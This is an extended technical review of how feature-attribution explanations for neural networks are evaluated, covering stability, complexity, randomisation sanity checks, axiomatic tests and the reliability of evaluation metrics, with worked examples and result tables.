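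SHAP's maps were nearly flat, which could explain both results. Their entropy, a measure of spread, was 2.378, close to the maximum of 2.398 for 11 features. A nearly flat map changes little in relative terms, but tiny random differences determine the order of its features. Flatness can't be the whole explanation, though, because LIME's maps were almost as flat and LIME had the worst score of the five, 510. The standard deviation of the scores across wines was also about nine times the mean, so a few extreme cases may dominate these averages.

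### When a faithful map has to change

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$, which showed earlier that correct methods can disagree, also shows why a faithful map can be unstable. The inputs (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) are only 0.014 apart and both give an output of 1, but the output depends on x₁ for the first input and on x₂ for the second.

| Method | Map at (1, 1.01) | Map at (1.01, 1) | Change in the map | Change divided by distance |
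|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 100 |
| Shapley value | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 0 | 0 |
| Always (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | 0 | 0 |

The gradient's map changes completely, and correctly, because a tiny change to x₁ affects the output only at the first input. The Shapley value stays the same because it measures something that is the same at both inputs. No robustness metric can distinguish the Shapley map here from one that is always (½, ½).

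Agarwal and colleagues likewise argue that a neural network's attribution map should vary where the network's behaviour differs. They trained a small network on points arranged in circles and added noise to some of the points. The predicted class stayed the same, but the hidden activations for some noisy copies were far from those of the original point and close to those of the other class. To allow for this, Relative Representation Stability divides the change in the map by the change in the activations, so a large change in the map is penalised less when the activations also change a lot.

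Relative Output Stability has no such allowance. At the point where the minimum function switches from one input to the other, the output doesn't change at all, so the denominator falls to its smallest permitted value and the gradient gets an enormous penalty.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) reviews another definition of stability, which requires the map to stay the same only when unimportant features change. This definition would not penalise the gradient here, but applying it to a real network requires knowing which features are unimportant, which is what the map is meant to show.

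### Making a map more stable

The 2018 paper *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* found that most existing attribution methods weren't robust even when the model was. One remedy is smoothing, which averages attributions over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does with gradients.

Yeh and colleagues found that smoothing an explanation can improve both its stability and its faithfulness. Smoothing the gradient for a network that reads handwritten digits cut Max-Sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and Infidelity, the squared error in predicting output changes, from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet photographs, smoothing Integrated Gradients roughly halved Max-Sensitivity, from 0.93 to 0.48, but barely changed Infidelity, which fell from 0.24 to 0.23.

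The same experiments also include a case where the two properties diverge. On ImageNet, the map with by far the lowest Infidelity, 0.04, had the highest Max-Sensitivity, 1.33, so a ranking by robustness would have put it last. Its low Infidelity is expected, because Yeh and colleagues designed the method to minimise it.

Smoothing also changes what the map describes. Near (1, 1), noisy copies of the input to the minimum function fall on both sides of the line where the two numbers are equal, so the average gradient is about (½, ½). This average summarises the neighbourhood well, but it is wrong about the effect of a tiny change at (1, 1.01). Sarpong and Commey conclude that the real tension is between being faithful at one point and being faithful on average around it, and that stability and faithfulness aren't strictly opposed.

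### Stability depends on the model and the method

A robustness score depends on the model as well as the attribution method, though it is often reported as a property of the method alone. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a limit on how fast a SmoothGrad map can change as the input moves. The limit is the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the amount of noise. A steeper model can therefore have less stable maps, and doubling the noise halves the limit for any model.

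*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) gives a more general limit on how much an attribution map can change with the input. The limit multiplies the output's sensitivity to the input by the map's sensitivity to the output. However, it fails for the gradient of the minimum function, because that gradient can change completely while the output stays the same.

Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that researchers can't call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. They tested three networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as tuberculosis and COVID-19. For each network, they compared each image's attribution maps from before and after fine-tuning, the stage of training that adjusts the network's earlier layers to the X-rays. This measures stability under further training,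 whereas the metrics above measure stability under small changes to the input.

They used two variants of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position by its own gradient, and Grad-CAM++ gives each grid of activations a single weight. To measure overlap, they kept the pixels that scored above 0.2 of the maximum and computed the IoU of the two resulting regions. They also reported the correlation between the full maps. The table shows averages over 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

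| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

The network with the most stable maps is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks swap places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times, although Elangovan and Ting call the change a complete reversal.

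The correlations support a stronger conclusion than the paper's: the choice of stability measure matters at least as much as the choice of attribution method. ResNet50V2, which the paper describes as a universal failure, has the highest correlation with both methods. InceptionV3 has the highest overlap with LayerCAM but the lowest correlation. A claim about stability should therefore name both the measure and the attribution method.

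These results also can't show that the less stable maps are worse. Fine-tuning changed the networks, and a network can classify an X-ray correctly before and after fine-tuning while using different evidence. A faithful map would then have to change. Elangovan and Ting advise testing at least two attribution methods and specifying the method when a medical device goes to a regulator for approval, and that advice is still sensible.

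### Three measures of complexity

Sparseness is the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income. The software takes absolute values and sorts the scores from lowest to highest, so that $a_{(1)}$ is the smallest and $a_{(N)}$ the largest, and computes

$$\mathrm{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} (2k - N - 1)\, a_{(k)}}{N \sum_{k=1}^{N} a_{(k)}}$$

The result is 0 if all pixels have the same score and close to 1 if only one pixel has a nonzero score. A higher value means a simpler map.

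The metric called Complexity is the entropy of the attribution shares. Each pixel's share $p_i$ is its absolute score divided by the total, and

$$\mathrm{Complexity} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy is 0 if one pixel has all the attribution and $\ln N$ if all $N$ pixels have equal shares. Effective Complexity counts the pixels whose absolute score exceeds a threshold. For both metrics, a lower value means a simpler map.

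The two 4-by-4 maps from the section on localisation can serve as an example. Map A has scores of 6, 4, 3, 3 and four 1s, and map B has scores of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3. All other pixels are zero.

| Metric | Map A | Map B | Simpler map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness (Gini index) | 0.68 | 0.71 | B |
| Complexity (entropy, in nats) | 1.85 | 1.60 | B |
| Effective Complexity, threshold 0.01 of the maximum | 8 | 5 | B |
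| Effective Complexity, threshold 0.2 of the maximum | 4 | 5 | A |

Map B is simpler on the first three measures because it uses five pixels instead of eight. Raising the threshold to 0.2 of the maximum removes map A's four 1s from the count, which makes map A the simpler map on that measure. Klein and colleagues warn that this threshold can have a large effect and suggest tuning it for each dataset.

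Sparseness and Complexity, by contrast, nearly always agree. Stassin and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.94 and 1.00, so reporting both adds almost nothing.

### Why a compact region can count as complex

None of these formulas uses pixel positions, so scattering map B's five pixels across a much larger image would leave its entropy at 1.60.

This puts coarse maps at a disadvantage. In a network that ends in a 7-by-7 grid, one cell covers 1,024 pixels of a 224-by-224 image. A map that highlights exactly one cell therefore covers about twice as many pixels as a map that highlights 500 single pixels scattered across the image.

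| Metric | One square region | 500 scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| Complexity | 6.93 | 6.21 |
| Effective Complexity | 1,024 | 500 |

The scattered map is simpler on all three metrics, although most people would describe the other one as a single square.

Klein and colleagues noticed this problem in LATEC's image results. The three complexity metrics gave similar rankings, but these didn't match how the maps looked. LRP's maps ranked as the simplest of the 17 methods on all three metrics, while Grad-CAM had an average rank of 12 and Grad-CAM++ one of 14. Klein and colleagues consider the maps from the Grad-CAM family more localised and less noisy. They suspect that treating pixels independently may work for the small images on which researchers first presented these metrics, but not for larger ones.

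Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. Score-CAM, which is just as coarse, had a middling average rank of 8, and the plain gradient, which has pixel-level detail, averaged 12.3. Settings may matter too. Expected Gradients produced the most complex maps on every metric in LATEC, but GradientShap, which Klein and colleagues treat as the same method, produced the sparsest maps when Hedström computed Sparseness directly in her notebook.

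Klein and colleagues recommend developing better metrics or falling back on user studies, but they don't propose a new formula. One simple option would be to average every map over the same grid before scoring it, as *Playing the Network Backward* did for the Pointing Game. With a 7-by-7 grid, the single square would have an entropy of 0 and the 500 scattered pixels an entropy of about 3.8, close to the maximum of 3.9. This would reverse their order, but it would also ignore any simplicity at a finer scale, such as a thin line that crosses many cells. The grid size would also be another setting to choose.

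### What the scores are good for

It is reasonable to prefer the more stable or the simpler of two maps only if they are about equally faithful, because the faithful map may be complex. Suppose a model adds up 16 inputs with equal weights, and every input is 1. The correct map is uniform, which gives the worst possible Sparseness (0) and Complexity (2.77). Any simpler map would misrepresent the model. In LATEC, LRP came first on all three complexity metrics for images but 11th or lower on ten of the eleven faithfulness metrics. The faithfulness metrics have their own problems, but this result gives no reason to treat a simple map as correct.

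How much either property matters can also depend on what the reader needs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, and in a different way for each image. A developer looking for faults needs a map that includes the noise, even if this makes the map unstable. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the images needs a map of the evidence that the model uses consistently, and that map should perhaps be even more stable than the model.

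Stability is a requirement in its own right when someone has a motive to manipulate the explanation. If an invisible change to an image can change the map without changing the prediction, an auditor can't rely on the map. Simplicity matters when a reader has little time, but in that case it should probably be measured by the number of separate regions, which none of the three complexity metrics counts.

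High instability can reveal that a map is a poor guide to the effect of larger input changes. Yeh and colleagues show that if a map changes much more than the model's output does, its Infidelity must be high for at least some nearby input. For example, the gradient of the minimum function at (1, 1.01) is (1, 0), which implies that lowering x₂ by 0.5 will have no effect, but the output falls by 0.49. Low instability doesn't show that a map is faithful, though, because a constant map is perfectly stable.

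## What do randomisation and axiomatic tests establish?

Randomisation and axiomatic tests can both show that an attribution method is unfit for a particular purpose. Researchers also use randomisation scores to rank the methods that pass, but such rankings are much harder to justify.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the test that Quantus calls the Model Parameter Randomisation Test (MPRT):

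1. Make an attribution map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values.
3. Make a new map for the same image and class.
4. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
5. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until no trained weights remain.

If the map stays the same as the network's weights are randomised, it can't depend on what the network learned. An edge detector would fail this test because it produces plausible outlines of a bird without using a network.

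Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers and left the others as trained. In a separate data randomisation test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The main experiment randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages. Other experiments tested smaller networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on a similar set of clothing images. The experiments measured similarity by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the scores, and by two measures of visual structure. One was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

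Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, so Adebayo and colleagues counted both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM (its product with Grad-CAM) maps did not change, however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients and gradient×input gave mixed results. The bird remained visible in their maps after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

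Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail the randomisation tests are unsuitable for tasks such as debugging a model, and that looking at the maps is a poor way to identify them. But which methods passed depended on the similarity measure. On SSIM, Grad-CAM was in the top group with Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses a one-layer network to show why a network with random weights can still outline a bird. The network slides a single 3-by-3 filter over the image, and each position switches on or off. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine positions around it are on. This pattern is constant across a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the filter's weights.

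### Explaining a different class

The Random Logit test leaves the network unchanged and varies which logit, or raw class score, the method explains. It compares the map for the correct class with the map for a class chosen at random. Very similar maps suggest that the method can't show why the network chose one class over another.

*When Explanations Lie* (2019) found two separate groups of methods. One group gave almost identical maps for both classes, with an SSIM very close to 1, while the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The methods split into the same groups when the weights were random.

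The cause is that different starting signals become alike on their way back through the layers. Suppose "cat" starts as (1, 0) and "dog" as (0, 1), and each layer turns a signal (*a*, *b*) into (2*a* + *b*, *a* + 2*b*). After three layers the signals are (14, 13) and (13, 14). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two signals point the same way, has risen from 0 to 0.997. It rises because every weight in the example is positive. A layer that turns (*a*, *b*) into (*a* − *b*, *a* + *b*) would keep the two signals at right angles. In the paper's measurements, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for every method traced this way except DeepLIFT and one version of LRP.

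Attribution maps for two classes can be very similar without being wrong, because both classes may depend on the same pixels. For example, a dog's face can be evidence for one breed and against another, and the two maps will look alike if the software drops the sign of each attribution.

### The dispute over the 2018 study

The argument began earlier in 2018, when Adebayo and colleagues presented a workshop version of the full study. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* claimed that random and trained networks produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in June with a note that has the same title, prefixed by "A Note about".

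They traced the similarity to two choices in the workshop paper, which took absolute values and included pixels whose score is zero for any network. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients always gives black pixels a score of zero, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. Those shared zeros are enough to give two otherwise unrelated maps a rank correlation of about 0.98.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. It fell no further because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel's brightness, which is the same for both networks. Multiplying the images by random numbers gave almost the same figure, 0.424. When they kept the signs of the attributions, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

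Sundararajan and Taly examined only one method on one dataset and did not claim to have shown that attribution maps are trustworthy. They agreed that careless displays can mislead people. The full study in October included signed correlations and reported how they contrasted with the maps' appearance. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues later confirmed that multiplying by the input keeps maps similar whatever the weights. They also found that the conclusions for images do not carry over directly to text.

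Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the tasks used in the randomisation tests. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to the digit. Similar maps could then be correct for both networks. ImageNet photographs, which often show one central object, may have the same problem.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different features from a random one. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and separate networks learned to identify one or the other. They also paired small ImageNet pictures so that only one determined the label. On these tasks, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave maps that differed visibly from those of a random network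 and highlighted the right object.

These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation never depends on the model, but they do not show that the method is as good as the gradient. The evidence consists of example maps without similarity scores. The experiments also compared different networks, so a method could pass them and still give the same map for every class of a single network.

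### Noise and half-random networks

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did worse than gradient methods on the randomisation test, but much better on a removal test that replaced high-scoring patches with blurred ones. This disagreement doesn't show which test is wrong. Song and colleagues found that blurring a map tends to improve its score on removal tests, so those tests may simply favour less noisy maps. Binder and colleagues' stronger argument concerns how the randomisation test works.

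For a patch from two maps *A* and *B*, SSIM is roughly

$$\frac{2\,m_A m_B}{m_A^2 + m_B^2} \times \frac{2c}{v_A + v_B}$$

where *m* is a mean, *v* a variance and *c* the covariance of the two patches. The exact formula also adds a small constant to the top and bottom of each fraction. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, so their SSIM is close to zero, the best possible result in this test.

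Noise can therefore hide a failure. Suppose a method always produces the same edges and adds fresh noise with the same variance as the edges. The covariance is then half the variance of each map, and SSIM is about 0.5. A method without noise that loses 30% of its structure would score about 0.7 and rank lower. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage on this test.

Binder and colleagues also point out that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers trained. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no random classifier above them can, so a faithful map must still give the lake a score of zero. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. If one group of neurons has activations at least five times as large as those of another group of the same size, then by their formula there is at most about a 6% chance that random weights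 give the weaker group the larger positive contribution.

In ResNets, skip connections carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, and the LRP map hardly changed. The small change in the map was correct because the network still behaved much as before.

The argument about trained lower layers applies only while some layers are still trained. It does not explain why a map stays the same after the whole network has been randomised, although skip connections and the task can still produce some similarity. Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test but recommend using it only to detect whether randomisation has any effect.

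### The revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two replacements, both now in Quantus. Smooth MPRT averages the maps for 50 noisy copies of the image before measuring similarity, and also randomises from the bottom layer up. Averaging removes much of the noise that had favoured gradients, and their similarity scores rose strongly, while those of Guided Backpropagation barely changed. The largest gap between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

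Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps directly. It measures the complexity ξ of the original map *a* and of the map *â* from a fully random network:

$$\mathrm{eMPRT} = \frac{\xi(\hat{a}) - \xi(a)}{\xi(a)}$$

A positive score means the map became more complex, as Hedström and colleagues expect when a network has nothing useful to explain. They sort the map's attribution scores into 100 bins and compute the entropy of the bin counts. A uniform map has the lowest possible entropy by this measure, because all its scores fall in one bin, but the highest possible score on the Complexity metric.

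Efficient MPRT avoids the bias of SSIM, but its bin counts don't record position. If randomisation changes attributions of 4, 1, 1 and 0 to 0, 1, 4 and 1, three of the four positions change, yet the Efficient MPRT score is zero. An edge detector also scores zero, because its output doesn't depend on the model. A zero score can therefore mean either that the map doesn't depend on the model or that its attributions have moved.

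The new tests changed the rankings considerably. Under Efficient MPRT, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. A control map of random numbers ranked lower than under the original test, as it should, but still ranked above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad in some settings. Hedström and colleagues found the revised tests somewhat more reliable overall, though not in every setting.

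The direction of randomisation also matters. Randomising a single layer at either end cut accuracy on ImageNet to chance, about 0.1%. But the maps, including those from Guided Backpropagation and from LRP with only positive contributions, changed more when randomisation started at the bottom. All the tested methods showed some change, so they passed the yes-or-no version of the test.

| Conclusion from 2018 | Standing after the later work |
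|---|---|
| A map that ignores the weights can't explain the model | undisputed |
| Looking at a map doesn't show whether it depends on the weights | still holds |
| Guided Backpropagation barely responds to random top layers | still holds for ordinary image classifiers |
| Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model | too strong, since its maps change with the lower layers and the task |
| Integrated Gradients maps stay similar | true of their appearance and absolute scores, false of signed scores |
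| Gradient methods are better because their maps change more | not established, since noise produces the same result |

The remaining criticism of Guided Backpropagation is serious for anyone debugging a classifier, because a map that depends mainly on the lower layers may show which patterns the network detects but not how it uses them to choose a class.

### Three axioms

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output between a reference input *x′* and the actual input:

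$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$ outputs 5 at the input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference point, here (0, 0), to the input. At a fraction *t* of the way along this line, the gradient is (2 + 3*t*, *t*), so its average is (3.5, 0.5). Multiplying by the changes in the inputs, 1 and 3, gives scores of 3.5 and 1.5.

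| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | yes |
| Shapley value | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5 | yes |
| Gradient×input | 5 | 3 | 8 | no |
| Occlusion | 5 | 3 | 8 | no |
| Equal shares | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | yes |

Occlusion fails completeness because it counts the product $x_1x_2$ twice, once for each input. This failure rules a method out only if its scores are meant to divide up the output.

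Completeness also helps find mistakes. For a weighted sum, Adebayo and colleagues give each input's Integrated Gradients score as half its weight times the change in the input. With weights of 3 and 2 and both inputs going from 0 to 1, the scores would be 1.5 and 1, which add up to 2.5, but the output changes by 5. The factor of one half is therefore an error, though the formula appears only in a side discussion.

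Non-Sensitivity requires a score of zero for exactly those features the model does not respond to. Quantus counts the mismatches, so lower is better. The result can depend on how far the test moves each feature. If a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, Integrated Gradients gives $x_2$ a score of zero at (1, 3). That score counts as correct if the test varies $x_2$ between 2 and 4, because the output never changes, but it counts as a mismatch if the test lets $x_2$ fall below 1, which changes the output.

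Input Invariance requires an attribution map to stay the same when a constant is added to the input and the model cancels it out. Suppose one model computes $3x_1 + 2x_2$ on (1, 1), and a second model receives (2, 2) but subtracts 1 from each input before doing the same computation. Both models output 5 and compute the same function of the original data, so their maps should match. The gradient is (3, 2) for both, so it passes. Gradient×input fails because it gives (3, 2) for the first model and (6, 4) for the second. Integrated Gradients also fails if the reference stays at (0, 0) for both models, but passes if the second model's reference shifts with the data to (1, 1).

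### Passing every test with an empty map

The equal-shares map in the table shows why completeness is not enough. It is conservative (its scores add up to the output) and continuous (a small change in the output changes each score only slightly). But it gives both inputs the same score however the model uses them. It would fail Non-Sensitivity if the model ignored one of the inputs, but a map that gave equal shares only to the inputs that affect the output would pass.

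An attribution method can pass both axiomatic and randomisation tests without measuring how much each feature matters. For example, a program could use the model's output to seed a random number generator, give a random positive number to every feature the model responds to, and scale the numbers to add up to the change in output. The resulting map is complete and satisfies Non-Sensitivity, as well as Input Invariance if the reference moves with the data. It also changes completely when the weights or the class are randomised, because the output changes. But apart from leaving out unused features, it contains no information about which features matter more. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe the randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient.

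### Rejecting a method and ranking methods

Failing a randomisation test is a good reason to reject a method for tasks that depend on the trained weights, provided the test meets four conditions. Randomising the weights must have changed the network's output, and the trained network should rely on something that a random one would not. The comparison should keep the signs of the scores where they carry meaning and leave out pixels that the method's formula always scores as zero. If the maps from before and after randomisation are still nearly identical, the method is probably missing what the network learned.

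*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) uses the test in this limited way. Its maps looked rather like edge-detector output, so the researchers compared maps from a trained network with maps from a fully random one on 100 ImageNet photographs. The correlation was 0.28 and the highlighted regions had an IoU of 0.04, which is good evidence that the maps aren't just edges.

Ranking methods by these numbers would require knowing how much a correct map should change, which nobody knows for an ordinary network. That amount also depends on the measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps built into an image transformer before and after full randomisation. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure, but their top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative scores can have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight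 different places.

Scoring how closely a method satisfies an axiom has a similar problem. Software approximates Integrated Gradients by adding up gradients at a limited number of points. With ten points, starting at the reference, the scores in the example above add up to 4.7 instead of 5. More points would bring the sum closer to 5, so the error partly depends on how much computing time the researcher used.

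Recent papers take only part of the criticism into account. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) acknowledges the shortcomings of top-down randomisation and calls the test a complementary diagnostic, but still describes the version with the lowest similarity as performing "best". *Playing the Network Backward* omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and instead reports the rank correlation of absolute scores. Random noise also brings that correlation close to zero, and taking absolute values discards the signs, whose inclusion changed the result for Integrated Gradients in 2018.

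## Does a metric give consistent verdicts?

A metric is reliable if it gives about the same result under the same conditions, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is reliable but not valid. A scale that shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it can't be valid either, so a metric must be reliable to be valid.

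Without correct maps, nobody can measure the validity of a faithfulness metric directly because, as Hedström and colleagues point out, a score computed from an unverifiable map can't be verified either. Testing reliability requires only repeated measurements. Comparing metrics can sometimes refute validity, because if two metrics of the same property rank methods in opposite orders, at least one ranking is wrong. But agreement between metrics doesn't confirm validity, since they may share an error.

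### Treating images as raters

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues made the first systematic check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019). They tried to create correct saliency maps, using images built on rules from tests of human visual reasoning. This worked only for very simple models, and the results generalised poorly to more complex ones. They then turned to psychometrics, the study of psychological testing, where researchers also have to judge tests without knowing the true answers.

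They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which reached 86% accuracy, and made maps for all 10,000 test images. They used the plain gradient, gradient×input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of SHAP), with an edge detector as a control. The two metrics were AOPC and Faithfulness, which Quantus calls Faithfulness Estimate. AOPC is the average fall in output as pixels are removed, starting from either the most or the least relevant. They removed pixels by replacing them with either the average colour or random colours.

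In their analogy, each image is a rater who ranks the attribution methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the raters agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings agree no more than random rankings would.

Suppose a metric ranks three methods A, B, C on two images and B, A, C on a third. $D_o$ is the average squared difference between a method's ranks on two images, taken over all methods and all pairs of images, which is 4/9 here. $D_e$ is the same average over all pairs of the nine ranks, regardless of method, which is 1.5. Alpha is therefore about 0.70. With thousands of images, alpha is almost exactly the average rank correlation between the rankings for two images.

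The table gives some of the alphas that Tomsett and colleagues found.

| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Average colour, real methods only | Random colours, real methods only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| AOPC, most relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
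| AOPC, least relevant first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| AOPC, least relevant first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The highest value is 0.48, well below the 0.65 that they cite as a common threshold. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies Krippendorff's own limits, which are slightly stricter, at 0.80 for reliable and 0.67 for tentative. The value drops from 0.48 to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked near the bottom so regularly that it made the rankings look more consistent across images.

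### What a low alpha means

A low alpha means that the ranking for one image says little about the ranking for the next. This matters to a doctor who wants to know whether the map for one particular scan is faithful. It matters much less to a researcher who averages over a large test set. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychometrics, gives the reliability of an average over *n* raters whose rankings have an average correlation of *r*:

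$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

With *r* = 0.10, the reliability is 0.63 for 15 images and 0.999 for 10,000. So a metric can be close to useless for a single image and still produce almost the same average ranking on every large sample. The CIFAR-10 results fit this. AOPC scores varied widely between individual images, but the average scores had very narrow confidence intervals.

A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean the metric is inaccurate, either. If Grad-CAM is more faithful on some images and LRP on others, a perfect metric would rank them differently from image to image and get a low alpha. Without correct maps to compare against, we can't separate this variation from error in the metric.

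### Two orders of removal, two rankings

The more serious problem in this experiment is that the average rankings depend on which pixels are removed first. When removal began with the most relevant pixels, gradient×input came first with average-colour replacement and DeepSHAP came first with random colours. When it began with the least relevant pixels, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, DeepSHAP was third and gradient×input was last. With 10,000 images, chance can't explain this reversal. Each version of the test is stable on average, but they can't both be valid measures of the same property.

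Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons why edge-like maps score well when the least relevant pixels are removed first. These maps assign low relevance to large areas of uniform colour, and painting such areas in the average colour removes little information.

The second cause is negative scores. For gradient×input and DeepSHAP, the "least relevant" pixels were those with the most negative scores, which are supposed to be evidence against the class, so removing them should raise the output. But the network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so its output had little room to rise but could easily fall. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or lower, both methods did better than random. A different definition of "least relevant", such as the scores closest to zero, might also have changed the ranking.

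Faithfulness and AOPC with the most relevant pixels replaced first are both meant to measure faithfulness, but their correlation across images ranged from only 0.00 for DeepSHAP to 0.34 for the gradient. The most strongly correlated pair was the same AOPC test run with each of the two replacement values, at 0.57 to 0.77.

The AOPC scores from the two orders of removal were positively correlated for all five kinds of map, from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for DeepSHAP. The paper describes the correlation as "highly variable", but it is odder that it was positive, because a good map should have a high AOPC when the most relevant pixels are removed first and a low one when the least relevant are removed first. The correlation is probably positive because removing almost any pixels from some images lowers the output, which raises both scores. Much of the variation in AOPC between images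 may therefore reflect the image and the network rather than the map.

Tomsett and colleagues caution that they tested one model on one task, and that their results illustrate what can go wrong and are not general statements about these metrics. Later papers often omit this limit. Sarpong and Commey cite the study as showing that the method ranked highest by one metric is "often ranked lowest by another", but a test of one small network can't establish that. Their advice to report several metrics and the disagreements between them is still good.

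### How MetaQuantus tests a metric

Alpha measures only whether images agree. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* adds a second requirement, that a metric should respond when something important changes. Hedström and colleagues built a companion to Quantus, called MetaQuantus, that tests both:

1. Score a set of attribution methods on a set of images with the metric under test.
2. Make a minor change, one that leaves the predicted class the same. This is either faint noise on the image (between −0.001 and 0.001 per pixel) or slight noise on the network's weights.
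3. Make new maps and score them again. A good metric should give similar scores and the same ranking.
4. Make a disruptive change, one that alters the predicted class, using much stronger noise on the image or the weights.
5. Make and score maps again, still for the originally predicted class. A good metric should now give clearly different and worse scores.
6. Repeat the changes several times and combine the results.

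The combined score is the average of four parts, each between 0 and 1.

| | After a minor change | After a disruptive change |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of scores | average *p*-value | 1 minus the average *p*-value |
| Consistency of ranking | share of methods that keep their rank | share of scores that get worse |

The *p*-values come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether one set of scores is systematically higher than another. A high *p*-value means the test found no clear systematic difference.

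For ImageNet, they tested two metrics from each of five groups on 206 photographs, using a ResNet-18 and three gradient-based attribution methods. The second column below gives the average over the tests on images and on weights, with the standard deviation over repeated runs. The last two columns give the ranking parts, also averaged over both tests.

| Metric | Combined score | Rank kept after a minor change | Score worse after a disruptive change |
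|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Flipping | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation Test | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Sparseness | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Max-Sensitivity | 0.61 ± 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
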